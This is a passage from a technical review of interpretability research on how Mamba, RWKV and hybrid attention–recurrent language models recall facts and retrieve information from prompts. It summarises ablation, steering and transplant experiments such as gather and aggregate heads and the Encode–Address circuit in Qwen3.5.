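The result for the subject is the best supported, because it also appeared in Falcon-Mamba, Llama 3 and Mistral and agrees with Sharma and colleagues' transplants.

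When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Falcon-Mamba showed a similar rise. Endy and colleagues do not explain this. Removing information alone should not make a model nearly certain of the right answer, so the intervention must also be changing something else. A drop in probability might likewise have causes other than missing information, especially if it appears in only one model.

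Because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, setting one token's entry to zero also leaves some of its information in place.

Endy and colleagues also compared features (channels of the recurrence) whose contents decay slowly with ones whose contents decay quickly. Blocking only the slowest third of features between the subject and the last token did nearly as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did little. This is partly expected, since a feature whose contents decay quickly can't carry a name across a sentence. The result is still useful because the decay rates depend partly on fixed weights, so a researcher can choose which features to examine before running any text.

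### A circuit for choosing a name

The correct continuation of "Ana, Ben and Orla went to the office. Ana and Orla gave a necklace to" is Ben, the only person named just once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have already traced a circuit for it in the transformer GPT-2 small.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for this circuit in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which gets about 96 per cent of the task's prompts right. When they corrupted each layer's input or removed its output, layers 0 and 39 stood out. They then looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass information between tokens for the model to succeed. Layer 39 was in every set, but layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them. Layer 0 therefore seems mainly to process each token separately,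 while layer 39 moves names to where the model needs them.

Layer 39 receives each name one token late. In the example, information about "Ana" would enter its state at the comma after the name. To check whether an earlier layer had moved it there, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted each position of the convolution's filter separately. The effect came from the position that looks one token back, which shows that layer 39's own convolution makes the shift. They don't know why it does so.

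They also used this location to change the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the vectors that entered the state one token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's preference to the intended name more than 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors contain the names in a simple, additive form.

The vectors were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but much less so between first and second mentions. The convolution in layer 39 can't reach back to the first sentence, so some earlier layer must mark a name as repeated. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how the model does this, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer.

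The same shift appears in other work. Most of the small Mamba models that Arora and colleagues trained on associative recall formed their links one token late. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares induction in Mamba and a transformer and finds the same algorithm in both, except for what it calls an "Off-by-One motif".

It is less clear whether Mamba and transformers represent the same concepts. *Towards Universality* used sparse autoencoders to compare their features and found that most were similar. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba groups features in ways specific to its architecture. However, the dictionaries it compares expand each model's vectors by different factors, and the paper acknowledges that this could affect the result.

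### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then names another country, a language model can usually give its capital. In transformers, some attention heads produce a function vector, which encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task when the prompt has no examples.

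Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, all with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method had three steps:

1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples.
2. They inserted each average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. This identified the most important heads.
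3. They added the averages from these heads to prompts without examples. In a separate test, they ablated the heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks.

Adding the vectors clearly improved the transformers and Mamba on tasks that draw on knowledge from training, such as naming capitals. Mamba-2 hardly improved, even though ablating its selected heads hurt performance about as much as in other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba-2's many heads may each be too small to encode a whole task.

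In both Hymba, a parallel hybrid, and Zamba2, a sequential hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, the most important heads were mainly attention heads. Steering the attention heads improved performance substantially, while steering the recurrent heads gave only small gains.

This is evidence that hybrids rely mainly on attention for the task, but each model has a weakness as a test. Hymba has 800 attention heads and only 32 Mamba heads, so a random selection would also be mostly attention heads. Its Mamba heads also contributed, since steering attention heads alone improved Hymba less than steering both types. Zamba2 is a better test of head selection because only 192 of its 2,560 heads are attention heads. But its recurrent layers are Mamba-2, which barely responded to steering even in a model without attention, so the method may be poor at detecting what Mamba-2 heads contribute.

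Function vectors explained much less on tasks that require understanding the prompt, such as classifying sentiment or hate speech. Steering had smaller and less regular effects on these tasks, and steering the recurrent heads of either hybrid worsened performance. All the models could still learn these tasks from examples, even when Wang, Tse and Zhu consistently swapped the labels so that knowledge from training would mislead the models. Some other mechanism must therefore be involved. Induction heads are one candidate, but the study did not test them.

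### How thin the evidence on RWKV is

The table shows the largest model from each family in these studies.

| Finding tested | Mamba family | RWKV family |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in middle layers | Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | RWKV-4, 3 billion |
| Steering, including through the state | Mamba, 2.8 billion | RWKV-5, 7 billion |
| Knowledge the model doesn't state | Mamba, 2.8 billion | none |
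| Flow of facts between tokens | Falcon-Mamba, 7 billion | none |
| Indirect object identification | Mamba, 370 million | none |
| Function vectors | Mamba, 1.4 billion | none |

Unlike RWKV-4 and RWKV-5, RWKV-7 uses the delta rule, which makes it the RWKV model most similar to Gated DeltaNet, but most work on its state is descriptive. Peng and colleagues inspected the states of 1.5-billion-parameter models while they processed ten long books. The entries in RWKV-7's states stayed small throughout, while some in RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 reached values in the thousands.

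Peng and colleagues also measured the stable rank of each state, which roughly indicates how many directions the state uses. It is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions divided by the square of the largest strength. After the first 32 tokens, RWKV-7 had a lower stable rank than its predecessors, even though it does better on tests of long-term memory. They suggest that it stores information more compactly. The measure may also be misleading. A state with directions of strength 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of only 1.03, but a query can still retrieve information from all four directions.

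Some versions of RWKV-7 perform noticeably worse when the text lacks the special token that normally starts it, mainly when the answer is the text's first word and appears nowhere else. A researcher who omits the token could mistake this drop for a general limit on memory. Every RWKV-7 layer after the first also mixes its own values with values computed in the first layer, so transplanting the residual stream into a middle layer replaces only part of what that layer writes.

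Work from 2026 has mostly found uses for RWKV-7's state. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) trains a model to generate valid states, and *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) reuses stored states to represent texts in a search system. Young comes closer to explaining the mechanism by measuring how similar learned patterns are to RWKV-7's actual writes. The median similarity was 0.18, compared with 0.26 for Gated DeltaNet and 0.06 for Mamba-2. But Mamba-2 passed the replacement test in 88.1 per cent of cases despite having the lowest similarity, so this figure is weak evidence about whether the patterns would work in RWKV-7.

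### What to rely on when studying a hybrid

Lenses, probes and transplants of the residual stream are the safest methods to reuse, because they don't depend on how a layer moves information between tokens. The best-supported finding is that the subject's last token is important in factual recall. Researchers should check for the one-token shift in any hybrid whose recurrent layers have a short convolution, including Qwen3-Next, by testing both the name and the position after it.

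It is much riskier to assume that recurrent layers do the same job in a hybrid as in pure Mamba. In Mamba, the recurrent layers have to carry a name from the start of a prompt to its end because the model has no other way to move information that far. A hybrid can use attention for this instead, so its recurrent layers may do a quite different job.

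## Which layers of a hybrid retrieve facts from the prompt?

When a hybrid answers a question about its prompt, it usually retrieves the answer through a small number of attention heads. If researchers disable those heads, the model fails such questions but still does well on questions it can answer from training. Attention therefore seems necessary for most retrieval in the hybrids tested so far. The recurrent layers' contribution is less clear because most of these experiments did not alter them.

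### What the developers of Jamba and MiniMax-01 found

While developing Jamba, Lieber and colleagues compared a transformer, a pure Mamba model and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba scored about as well as the transformer on most benchmarks but did badly on a few. On one of these, which involves classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, Mamba scored 49 per cent, the transformer 84 and the hybrid 91.

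The prompt for this task contains several example reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative". Mamba often replied with something like "Very Good" or "3/10". It seems to have understood the reviews but not learned the labels from the examples. The hybrid used the right labels. Lieber and colleagues found 12 heads, spread over its three attention layers, that attended to the example labels just before the model gave its own. This looks like induction, although an attention pattern alone can't show that the model relied on these heads.

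MiniMax ran a similar comparison with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *MiniMax-01* reports that pure lightning attention did about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but worse on needle-in-a-haystack tests. A hybrid with softmax attention in every eighth layer did better on those tests than a model with softmax attention throughout.

MiniMax also trained models with windowed attention in place of the lightning layers. These models still had full attention in every eighth layer, but their other layers could attend to only the most recent 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

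| Parameters | Windowed and full attention, needle score | Lightning and full attention, needle score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.7 to 53.9 | 95.7 |
| 3 billion | 40.9 to 57.9 | 98.0 |

Both designs have the same share of full-attention layers, so those layers alone can't explain the hybrid's high score. The layers in between must also help, either by preparing the text for the search or by carrying some of the information.

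Recurrent models have the same weakness on ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) finds that models with attention are better than a purely recurrent one at predicting tokens that repeat something from earlier in the text.

### Does a larger state explain the hybrid's advantage?

It is odd that replacing seven-eighths of the attention layers should improve retrieval. *MiniMax-01* attributes the gain to capacity, which it defines as the size of a layer's recurrent state. To compare the two kinds of layer, it writes softmax attention as a recurrence too. For a query q, a head goes through the stored tokens one by one, from *j* = 1 to the current position, and updates a running total *s* and a running average *o*:

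sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + exp(q·kⱼ / √d), and oⱼ = (sⱼ₋₁/sⱼ) oⱼ₋₁ + (1 − sⱼ₋₁/sⱼ) vⱼ

After the last token, *o* is the usual softmax output. If *d* now stands for the combined width of all *h* heads, each head's running average has *d*/*h* numbers, so the heads together hold about *d*. In lightning attention, each head's state is a matrix with (*d*/*h*)² numbers, so the layer holds *d*²/*h*. *MiniMax-01* writes these capacities as O(*d*) and O(*d*²/*h*), where O means "grows in proportion to". In MiniMax-Text-01, they are about 8,000 and a million.

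But the recurrence for softmax attention needs every earlier kⱼ and vⱼ again for each new query, so the layer must keep them all in its KV cache. The O(*d*) figure covers only the working memory for one query, not the cache. In MiniMax-Text-01, the cache outgrows the lightning layer's state after only 512 tokens.

The argument also fails for pure models. If capacity in this sense determined retrieval, pure lightning attention should have beaten softmax attention on the needle tests, but it did worse.

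State size may still matter in comparisons between recurrent layers. MiniMax found that a larger linear-attention memory clearly improved its models. But state size doesn't explain why a hybrid would beat full attention, and a better explanation would have to show what the two kinds of layer do together.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues traced retrieval to individual heads. They started from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which state-space models tend to do worse than transformers, even when the two do equally well on other tests of knowledge. The model has to reply with the letter of the right option, so it needs to know the answer and find the letter beside it in the prompt.

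The researchers first removed layers from the transformer Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, starting from the end. Its average score on six knowledge tests fell steadily, but its MMLU score barely changed until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. They kept the shortest version that still did well, which had 18 of the original 32 layers, and looked for the attention heads it needed.

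With only one head left in each of its last two layers, this pruned model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Disabling either head lowered the score to about 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The average on the knowledge tests stayed at 39 per cent throughout, so the model had kept its knowledge but lost its ability to find the answer's letter.

Bick and colleagues call the first of these a gather head. At the line break after each option, it collects the option's letter and text into a single vector. The second, an aggregate head, works at the end of the prompt. It compares the vectors at the line breaks, puts most of its weight on the one for the right option, and copies the letter from it. This resembles induction, but a gather head can summarise a whole phrase instead of a single preceding token.

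The same heads help with plain lookups. Bick and colleagues gave the unpruned Llama a list of 20 words, each paired with a number, and asked for the number paired with one of them. It answered correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without the gather head and 62 per cent without the aggregate head. Other heads in the unpruned model can evidently partly compensate. The fall from 66 to 25 per cent shows how concentrated retrieval is in a model that has already lost those backup heads.

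### The same mechanism in state-space models

Bick and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models without attention: Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba, and Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2. The table gives MMLU scores, in per cent, for the pruned version of each model. (In Falcon-Mamba, the "heads" are single channels.)

| Pruned model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kinds kept | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
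|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Bick and colleagues tested whether these heads gather and aggregate by using the models' implicit attention matrices to restrict what each head could read. Gather heads could read only tokens within the same option, and aggregate heads only the line breaks. They report that the models still reached their normal accuracy. This somewhat overstates the result for Falcon-Mamba, whose pruned version reached only 86 per cent of its usual score. Restricting the heads is still a much better test than comparing attention maps by eye.

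Falcon-Mamba is also the more convincing of the two cases because its developers trained it independently. Llamba learned by imitating Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, so it is not surprising that its retrieval heads appear in the same two layers as Llama's.

The state-space models' maps are smoother and less precise. Their gather heads also pick up tokens from neighbouring options, and their aggregate heads spread some of their weight around the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, which blends neighbouring tokens. The lack of softmax, which sharpens attention, probably contributes too. State-space models seem to compensate by using more heads. Disabling the 30 heads that mattered most for lookups lowered Llamba-8B's MMLU score by only 2.6 points, while disabling 20 lowered the unpruned Llama's by 30 points.

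Bick and colleagues also tested how much of the gap comes from these few heads. They trained Mamba-2 layers separately to imitate each layer of Llama and assembled them into a model. It scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67. They then put back Llama's original layers one at a time. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring the layer with the main aggregate head raised it to 50 per cent. Restoring only that head raised it to 44 per cent, and adding a second aggregate head from the same layer brought it to 50.

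These findings appear to contradict Arora and colleagues, who concluded that transformers link keys to values while Mamba retrieves answers directly. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the models. They studied large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks, whereas Arora and colleagues trained models of at most three layers on artificial tasks. This is plausible, but Arora and colleagues' transplants between layers would also not detect a two-step process inside a single Mamba layer. The two groups may therefore have seen much the same algorithm, carried out within one layer in small models and across two in large ones.

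### What happens when a model has both kinds of layer

Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They chose nine attention heads that mattered for MMLU and blocked them at the last token only. The heads could still move information between earlier tokens, but they could no longer retrieve it for the answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70. The Mamba-2 layers, which were left intact, did not make up for the loss.

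Zamba2 therefore uses attention for the aggregate step. Bick and colleagues disabled only attention heads in this model, so the gather step could happen in either kind of layer. If it happens in a Mamba-2 layer, the attention head would search summaries produced by a recurrent layer.

The effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. When the researchers disabled 60 attention heads in Zamba2-7B, its score for extracting details from web pages fell from 91.7 to 39.6, and its score on mathematical word problems fell from 60.5 to 7.2. Its average on knowledge tests fell only from 70.6 to 66.5. Word problems also depend on retrieval, because solving one means going back repeatedly to the numbers in the question and to the steps already written.

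A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the format of the questions as on their content. With 20 retrieval heads disabled, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 points on a set of science questions in conversational form but only about 8 points on a version that compares the probabilities of complete answers. Jamba's developers may have seen the same effect when pure Mamba judged film reviews sensibly but answered in the wrong words. A recurrent model can therefore score poorly because it has trouble copying a label, even when it knows the answer.

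### Removing attention altogether

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, switched off all the attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B. The model could no longer find a fact planted in its prompt, although the general quality of its text fell only modestly. Keeping 2 of the 10 heads in each attention layer preserved nearly all of its retrieval ability.

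Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended this to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Their needle was a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which they hid among essays in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. They then varied how many heads each attention layer could use. At every token they kept the heads with the most focused attention, as measured by the entropy of their weights:

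H = −Σₛ aₛ log₂ aₛ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. The researchers set the output of the remaining heads to zero.

Jamba still scored 100 per cent with 27 of its 32 heads per layer. Its score then declined slowly down to about 6 heads and sharply below that. With no attention heads, both RecurrentGemma models scored zero, and Jamba scored about 3 per cent according to Michalak's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*. Giving the models the text and question twice, which helps pure recurrent models, made no difference.

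The researchers compared the normal Jamba with versions that kept 5 of its 32 attention heads or none. On MMLU, the score fell by 6 points with 5 heads and by about 42 points with none, to near random guessing. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, it fell by 9.1 points with 5 heads and by 6.6 with none. Attention matters much more for MMLU than for GLUE, which fits with Bick and colleagues' finding that MMLU depends on looking up the answer's letter.

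The paper's abstract reports that 84 per cent of MMLU performance was preserved, but the six-point fall is only 7.4 per cent of the original score, according to Michalak. The thesis also reports that needle retrieval fell by 16.4 per cent with the same 5 heads, so the 84 per cent probably refers to the needle test. If so, 15 per cent of the heads preserve most of Jamba's retrieval performance, but not nearly all of it.

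These heads aren't a fixed set either. The researchers chose the most focused heads afresh at each token, so a head could be active for one token and inactive for the next. The result shows that few heads are needed at each token, but a model permanently pruned to 15 per cent of its heads might do worse.

### How strong is the case for "only attention"?

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. Their method supports this conclusion because, in the main needle tests, they removed attention only while the model was writing its answer. The model had read the prompt normally, so its recurrent states contained whatever they usually would, but it still couldn't produce the needle from them.

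But removing attention also changed the residual stream, from which each recurrent layer computes the query it uses to read its state. A layer could have the needle in its state and still fail to retrieve it because the query was wrong. Some settings also damaged more than retrieval. When the researchers also removed attention while RecurrentGemma-2B was reading the prompt, one of its answers was "I am a programmer" over and over. A model in that condition would fail a needle test even if its recurrent layers had stored the needle.

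The choice of models also favours attention. RecurrentGemma's state is a vector without keys, so it was unlikely to support precise lookups. Michalak and Abreu did not test Gated DeltaNet or any other delta-rule layers, which are better suited to storing key-value pairs. *The Key Handoff* (2026) finds that in a sequential hybrid, a recurrent layer after the last attention layer can retrieve a fact from its own memory.

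It is safer to conclude only that these models need attention to report a fact from the prompt. To show that they need nothing else, researchers would also have to disrupt the recurrent layers without damaging the rest of the model.

In another experiment, Michalak and Abreu looked more closely at what the attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B do by blocking attention to particular tokens instead of removing whole heads. The unmodified model scored 50.3 per cent on their needle test.

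| While the model writes its answer, attention can reach | Prompt read normally | Needle also hidden while reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 50.3 | 63.0 |
| All tokens except the needle | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Only the needle | 85.7 | 53.0 |

Hiding the needle during the answer nearly eliminated retrieval, so the model must usually attend to the needle directly as it writes. Hiding all the other tokens improved retrieval, which suggests that they normally interfere with it. When the needle was hidden, the model retrieved it only occasionally, and only if it had been able to attend to the needle while reading the prompt. Presumably attention had already copied some of the needle's content to later positions.

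Michalak and Abreu also gave every token in the needle the same weight during the answer, and the score again fell to 3.7 per cent. The first attention patterns they inspected had peaked on the token that the model had to write next. They suspect that this peak moves along the sentence as the model copies it, which is how an induction head would behave. If so, equal weights would remove the information about which word comes next.

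Recurrent layers may also handle short-range recall without attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that linear layers are good at using knowledge from training and very short stretches of context, but that models need attention to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back. A hybrid could sensibly divide the work this way, but the argument rests on comparing transformers with linear models, and the paper only outlines the experiment that would test it in hybrids.

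### Keeping attention only where it is needed

If a few heads do the retrieving, it should be possible to keep those and replace the rest. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tried this with the transformer Llama-3.2-1B in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They disabled each of its 512 attention heads in turn and ranked them by how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They then kept the top few, replaced the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

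| Attention heads kept | Looking up values | Extracting details from web pages | MMLU | Commonsense completion (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 61.1 |
| Original transformer | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |

Ten attention heads, or 2 per cent, restored nearly all of the simple lookup ability and most of the ability to extract details. Completing everyday descriptions required no attention heads. Results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were similar. Adding a few attention heads to an otherwise recurrent model brings retrieval back, which is good evidence from the opposite direction to the removal studies.

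With those heads in place, the researchers could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with little loss. They suggest that purely recurrent models use much of a large state to make up for poor retrieval. If that is right, a recurrent layer's state may contain fewer verbatim details in a hybrid than in a purely recurrent model, and findings about memory in Mamba may not carry over to hybrids.

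*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) extended the idea using Gated DeltaNet, starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with 28 layers of 16 heads each. To find the model's retrieval heads, the researchers wrote a second version of each needle prompt with a different answer. They then ran the original prompt while replacing one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. A head's score is the resulting drop in preference for the right answer, as a share of the difference between the two unmodified runs. They held the outputs of later attention heads fixed to measure only the head's direct effect. They then looked for earlier heads that affected the answer by feeding information to the retrieval heads.

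Tan and colleagues called a head critical if its score was at least 0.01, and only 29 of the 448 heads (about 6.5 per cent) met that threshold. When they knocked out heads starting with the most important, retrieval collapsed after the first few, while knocking out the same number of random heads did far less damage. The critical heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both critical heads and several that the model could do without, so a design that makes each layer entirely attention or entirely recurrent can't keep the critical heads as attention while replacing the others in the same layer.

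HydraHead therefore mixes attention and Gated DeltaNet heads within a layer. To test whether the choice of heads matters, Tan and colleagues built versions that each kept a quarter of the attention heads, chosen in a different way. The needle-test scores are averages over the lengths shown, in tokens.

| How they chose the attention heads | One needle, 16,000–32,000 | One needle, 64,000–256,000 | Several keys, 16,000–32,000 | Several keys, 64,000–256,000 | Hard reasoning |
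|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 |
| At random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 26.2 |
| Highest scores across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 | 31.7 |

Choosing heads by score worked best in every case. Some of the advantage on the needle tests is expected, because Tan and colleagues ranked the heads on the same kinds of task. The smaller gain on hard reasoning is harder to explain this way and suggests that the selected heads are useful more generally.

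A version with seven Gated DeltaNet heads per attention head, and at least one attention head in every layer, averaged 54.3 on the needle tests. A hybrid with separate attention layers and a three-to-one ratio averaged 55.6. But that hybrid used lightning attention instead of Gated DeltaNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing within layers. Both models were also converted from transformers with relatively little further training. Models such as Qwen3.5, which are trained with both kinds of layer from the start, may distribute retrieval differently.

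### Where the attention layers should go

Most hybrids still use whole attention layers, so developers must decide where to place them. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares placements in models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters that mix attention with Mamba. Attention in the middle or later layers gave better predictions and benchmark scores than attention at the start, whatever the ratio of attention to Mamba. Bick and colleagues likewise found retrieval heads near the middle of the models they pruned, and recommend putting attention there. One likely reason is that earlier layers have to attach each key to its value before retrieval, as in induction.

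*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared hybrids of 340 million parameters trained with attention layers in different positions. Only some could recall facts from the prompt, although their standard language-modelling scores were nearly the same. A developer who relied on those scores could choose a placement that impairs recall without noticing.

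To see where recall happens, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream at every layer and token, and measured how accurately each could read the answer. In the hybrids that could recall, probe accuracy at the end of the prompt jumped at one particular layer. Transformers showed the same jump, but hybrids that couldn't recall did not. In both the small hybrids and Olmo Hybrid 7B, the researchers traced the jump to a small set of attention heads. They could identify some of these heads only by measuring how much each added to the answer token's score, so disabling heads one at a time may miss part of the circuit.

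## How do recurrent layers tell attention what to look up?

An attention head can retrieve "green" from a prompt only if its query matches the key at Ana's locker. The head computes that query from the residual stream at the last token, and in a hybrid, most of the earlier layers that wrote to it are recurrent. Recurrent layers could therefore influence what attention retrieves, even if attention does all the looking up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested this in several hybrids and traced the steps most fully in Qwen3.5-9B.

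### The dictionary task

Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, for example one that begins "elder=iron, carrot=red, cherry=steel, mango=wood". A question follows, such as "What is the value of mango?" The researchers also supply the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", and two asterisks that open bold text. The next token should be "wood". Every key and value is a single token, and the pairings are random, so the model can't answer from what it learned in training. The unmodified model answers at least 99 per cent of these prompts correctly.

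Two other formats have 100 prompts each. One presents the dictionary as a bulleted list and rewords the question. The other puts the value first, as in "iron is the value of elder".

According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers followed by an attention layer. Counting from 0, the attention layers are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. Zeng and colleagues mostly intervened on all three recurrent layers in a group together, because changing any single one except layer 0 had little effect.

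### Finding the reader

To locate retrieval, the researchers cut the model off after each layer in turn and read its prediction with the logit lens. They checked whether the right value scored higher than the other seven values in the dictionary, and rescaled the accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means as good as the full model:

(accuracy − 1/8) / (full model's accuracy − 1/8)

The result stayed at about 0 up to layer 18. Keeping attention layer 19 made it jump to 0.67, and with 24 layers it reached 0.94. Performance on six knowledge tests rose gradually, reaching only 0.47 of its full value at 24 layers.

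Zeng and colleagues call layer 19 the reader. The jump alone is not conclusive, since earlier layers might have held the answer in a form that the lens couldn't decode. But layer 19's attention pattern also supports this label, with a weight of 0.83 from the last token to the right dictionary entry.

### What the first block does

The researchers then removed one recurrent block at a time by zeroing the output of its recurrent layers at every token, leaving the feed-forward networks and all the attention layers in place. Without the first block (layers 0 to 2), accuracy fell to 0.01 and the reader's weight on the right entry fell to 0.06. Removing layer 0 alone lowered accuracy to 0.05.

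The first block might store the dictionary. To test what it contributes, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear map, which multiplies each token's vector by the same fixed matrix. They fitted the matrix to the block's usual inputs and outputs.

| First block | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Replaced with a token-by-token linear map | 1.00 | 44.7 |
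| Recurrent outputs set to zero | 0.00 | 1,059 |
| Removed, including feed-forward networks | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

The linear map processes each token separately, so it can't move information from "mango" to "wood", yet retrieval still worked perfectly. For this task, the block therefore only has to rewrite each token's vector in a form that later layers can use, which is why the researchers call it the Encode block. Perplexity rose, so the block must do more than this for ordinary text.

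In another test, they changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and then replaced the Encode block's output at "yellow" with its earlier output at "red". The model answered "red" in 98 per cent of cases. The residual stream still contained the original vector for "yellow", so the block's output must largely override it. This fits a measurement in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that the model's layer 0 changes the residual stream by about twice its incoming length, far more than any other layer.

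Non-hybrid models can also have a first layer with this kind of importance. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Removing any one of the model's feed-forward networks did little harm, unless it was the first.

Zeng and colleagues compare the Encode block to a gather head. Their own linear map is evidence against this, because it gathers nothing and retrieval still works. Some other part of the model must link each key to its value, and the experiments don't show which. The link can't always form at the value's position. In "iron is the value of elder", the model reads "iron" before "elder", so a later layer probably has to carry "iron" forward.

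### The block before the reader

Layers 16 to 18 are the last recurrent layers before the reader. When Zeng and colleagues removed this block, the model still answered every question in the main format correctly, and 76 per cent in the value-first format. But the reader's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the gap between the pre-softmax scores of the right value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6.

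The model still gave the answer because attention layers 23 and 27 also look it up. The recurrent layers after the reader carry a weaker signal about which key the question mentions, but it is enough for these later attention layers to find the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found a comparable backup in GPT-2 small, where some heads start copying names only when the usual heads are missing.

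Transplanting the output of layers 16 to 18 from one prompt to another can change which entry the model looks up, even though removal alone would suggest that the model can do without these layers. The researchers took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about "banana" and one about "ginger". While the model processed the ginger prompt, they replaced the block's output at the last token with its output from the banana prompt. The model then gave banana's value. Swaps like this worked in 99 of 100 pairs, and in 97 and 98 per cent of pairs in the other two formats. The reader's weight on the banana entry rose from at most 0.01 to 0.78.

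The two results are compatible because the later layers can use the weaker signal when the block adds nothing. If the block instead adds a request for the wrong key, that stronger signal dominates, and the later attention layers look up that key too. Zeng and colleagues call this block the Address block and the whole arrangement the Encode–Address circuit.

### Does the block change the query or the keys?

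Removing the Address block changes the residual stream at every token, so the reader might miss the right entry because of a poor query at the last token or poor keys in the dictionary. To separate these causes, Zeng and colleagues recorded the reader's queries and keys with and without the block, then recalculated its attention using the queries from one run and the keys from the other.

They measured how strongly the reader favours the right entry with

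selectivity = log a* − (1/7) Σⱼ log aⱼ

where a* is the attention on the right entry and the sum covers the other seven. In the unmodified model, selectivity was 5.45. It fell to 1.36 with queries computed without the block, but only to 4.80 with keys computed without it. If these are natural logarithms, the right entry normally gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. Altering the keys lowers this to about 120 times, and altering the query lowers it to about 4.

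The reader still ranked the right entry first on every prompt with the altered keys, and on about half the prompts with the altered queries. A random choice would be right one time in eight, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the query. Removing the preceding recurrent block (layers 12 to 14) weakened the query slightly but didn't change which entry ranked first.

The transplant works in a fairly simple way. The reader computes its query by multiplying the residual stream at the last token by a learned matrix W_Q. Write *a* for what the Address block added to that stream and *r* for everything else. Leaving out normalisation, position encoding and the feed-forward networks in between, the score for an entry with key k is

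q·k = (W_Q r)·k + (W_Q a)·k

Replacing *a* with the output from another prompt changes only the second term and leaves the dictionary's keys and values as they were. If the second term is large enough, a different entry gets the highest score.

### Where the request is stored

The Address block could get the request from its own recurrent states, or earlier layers could already have moved it to the last token. To test which, Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 from one run to the other, and let the model process the last token normally. The table compares the result with other transplants between the same kinds of prompts.

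| What the researchers copied from the other prompt | Share of answers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Address block's output at the last token | 0.99 |
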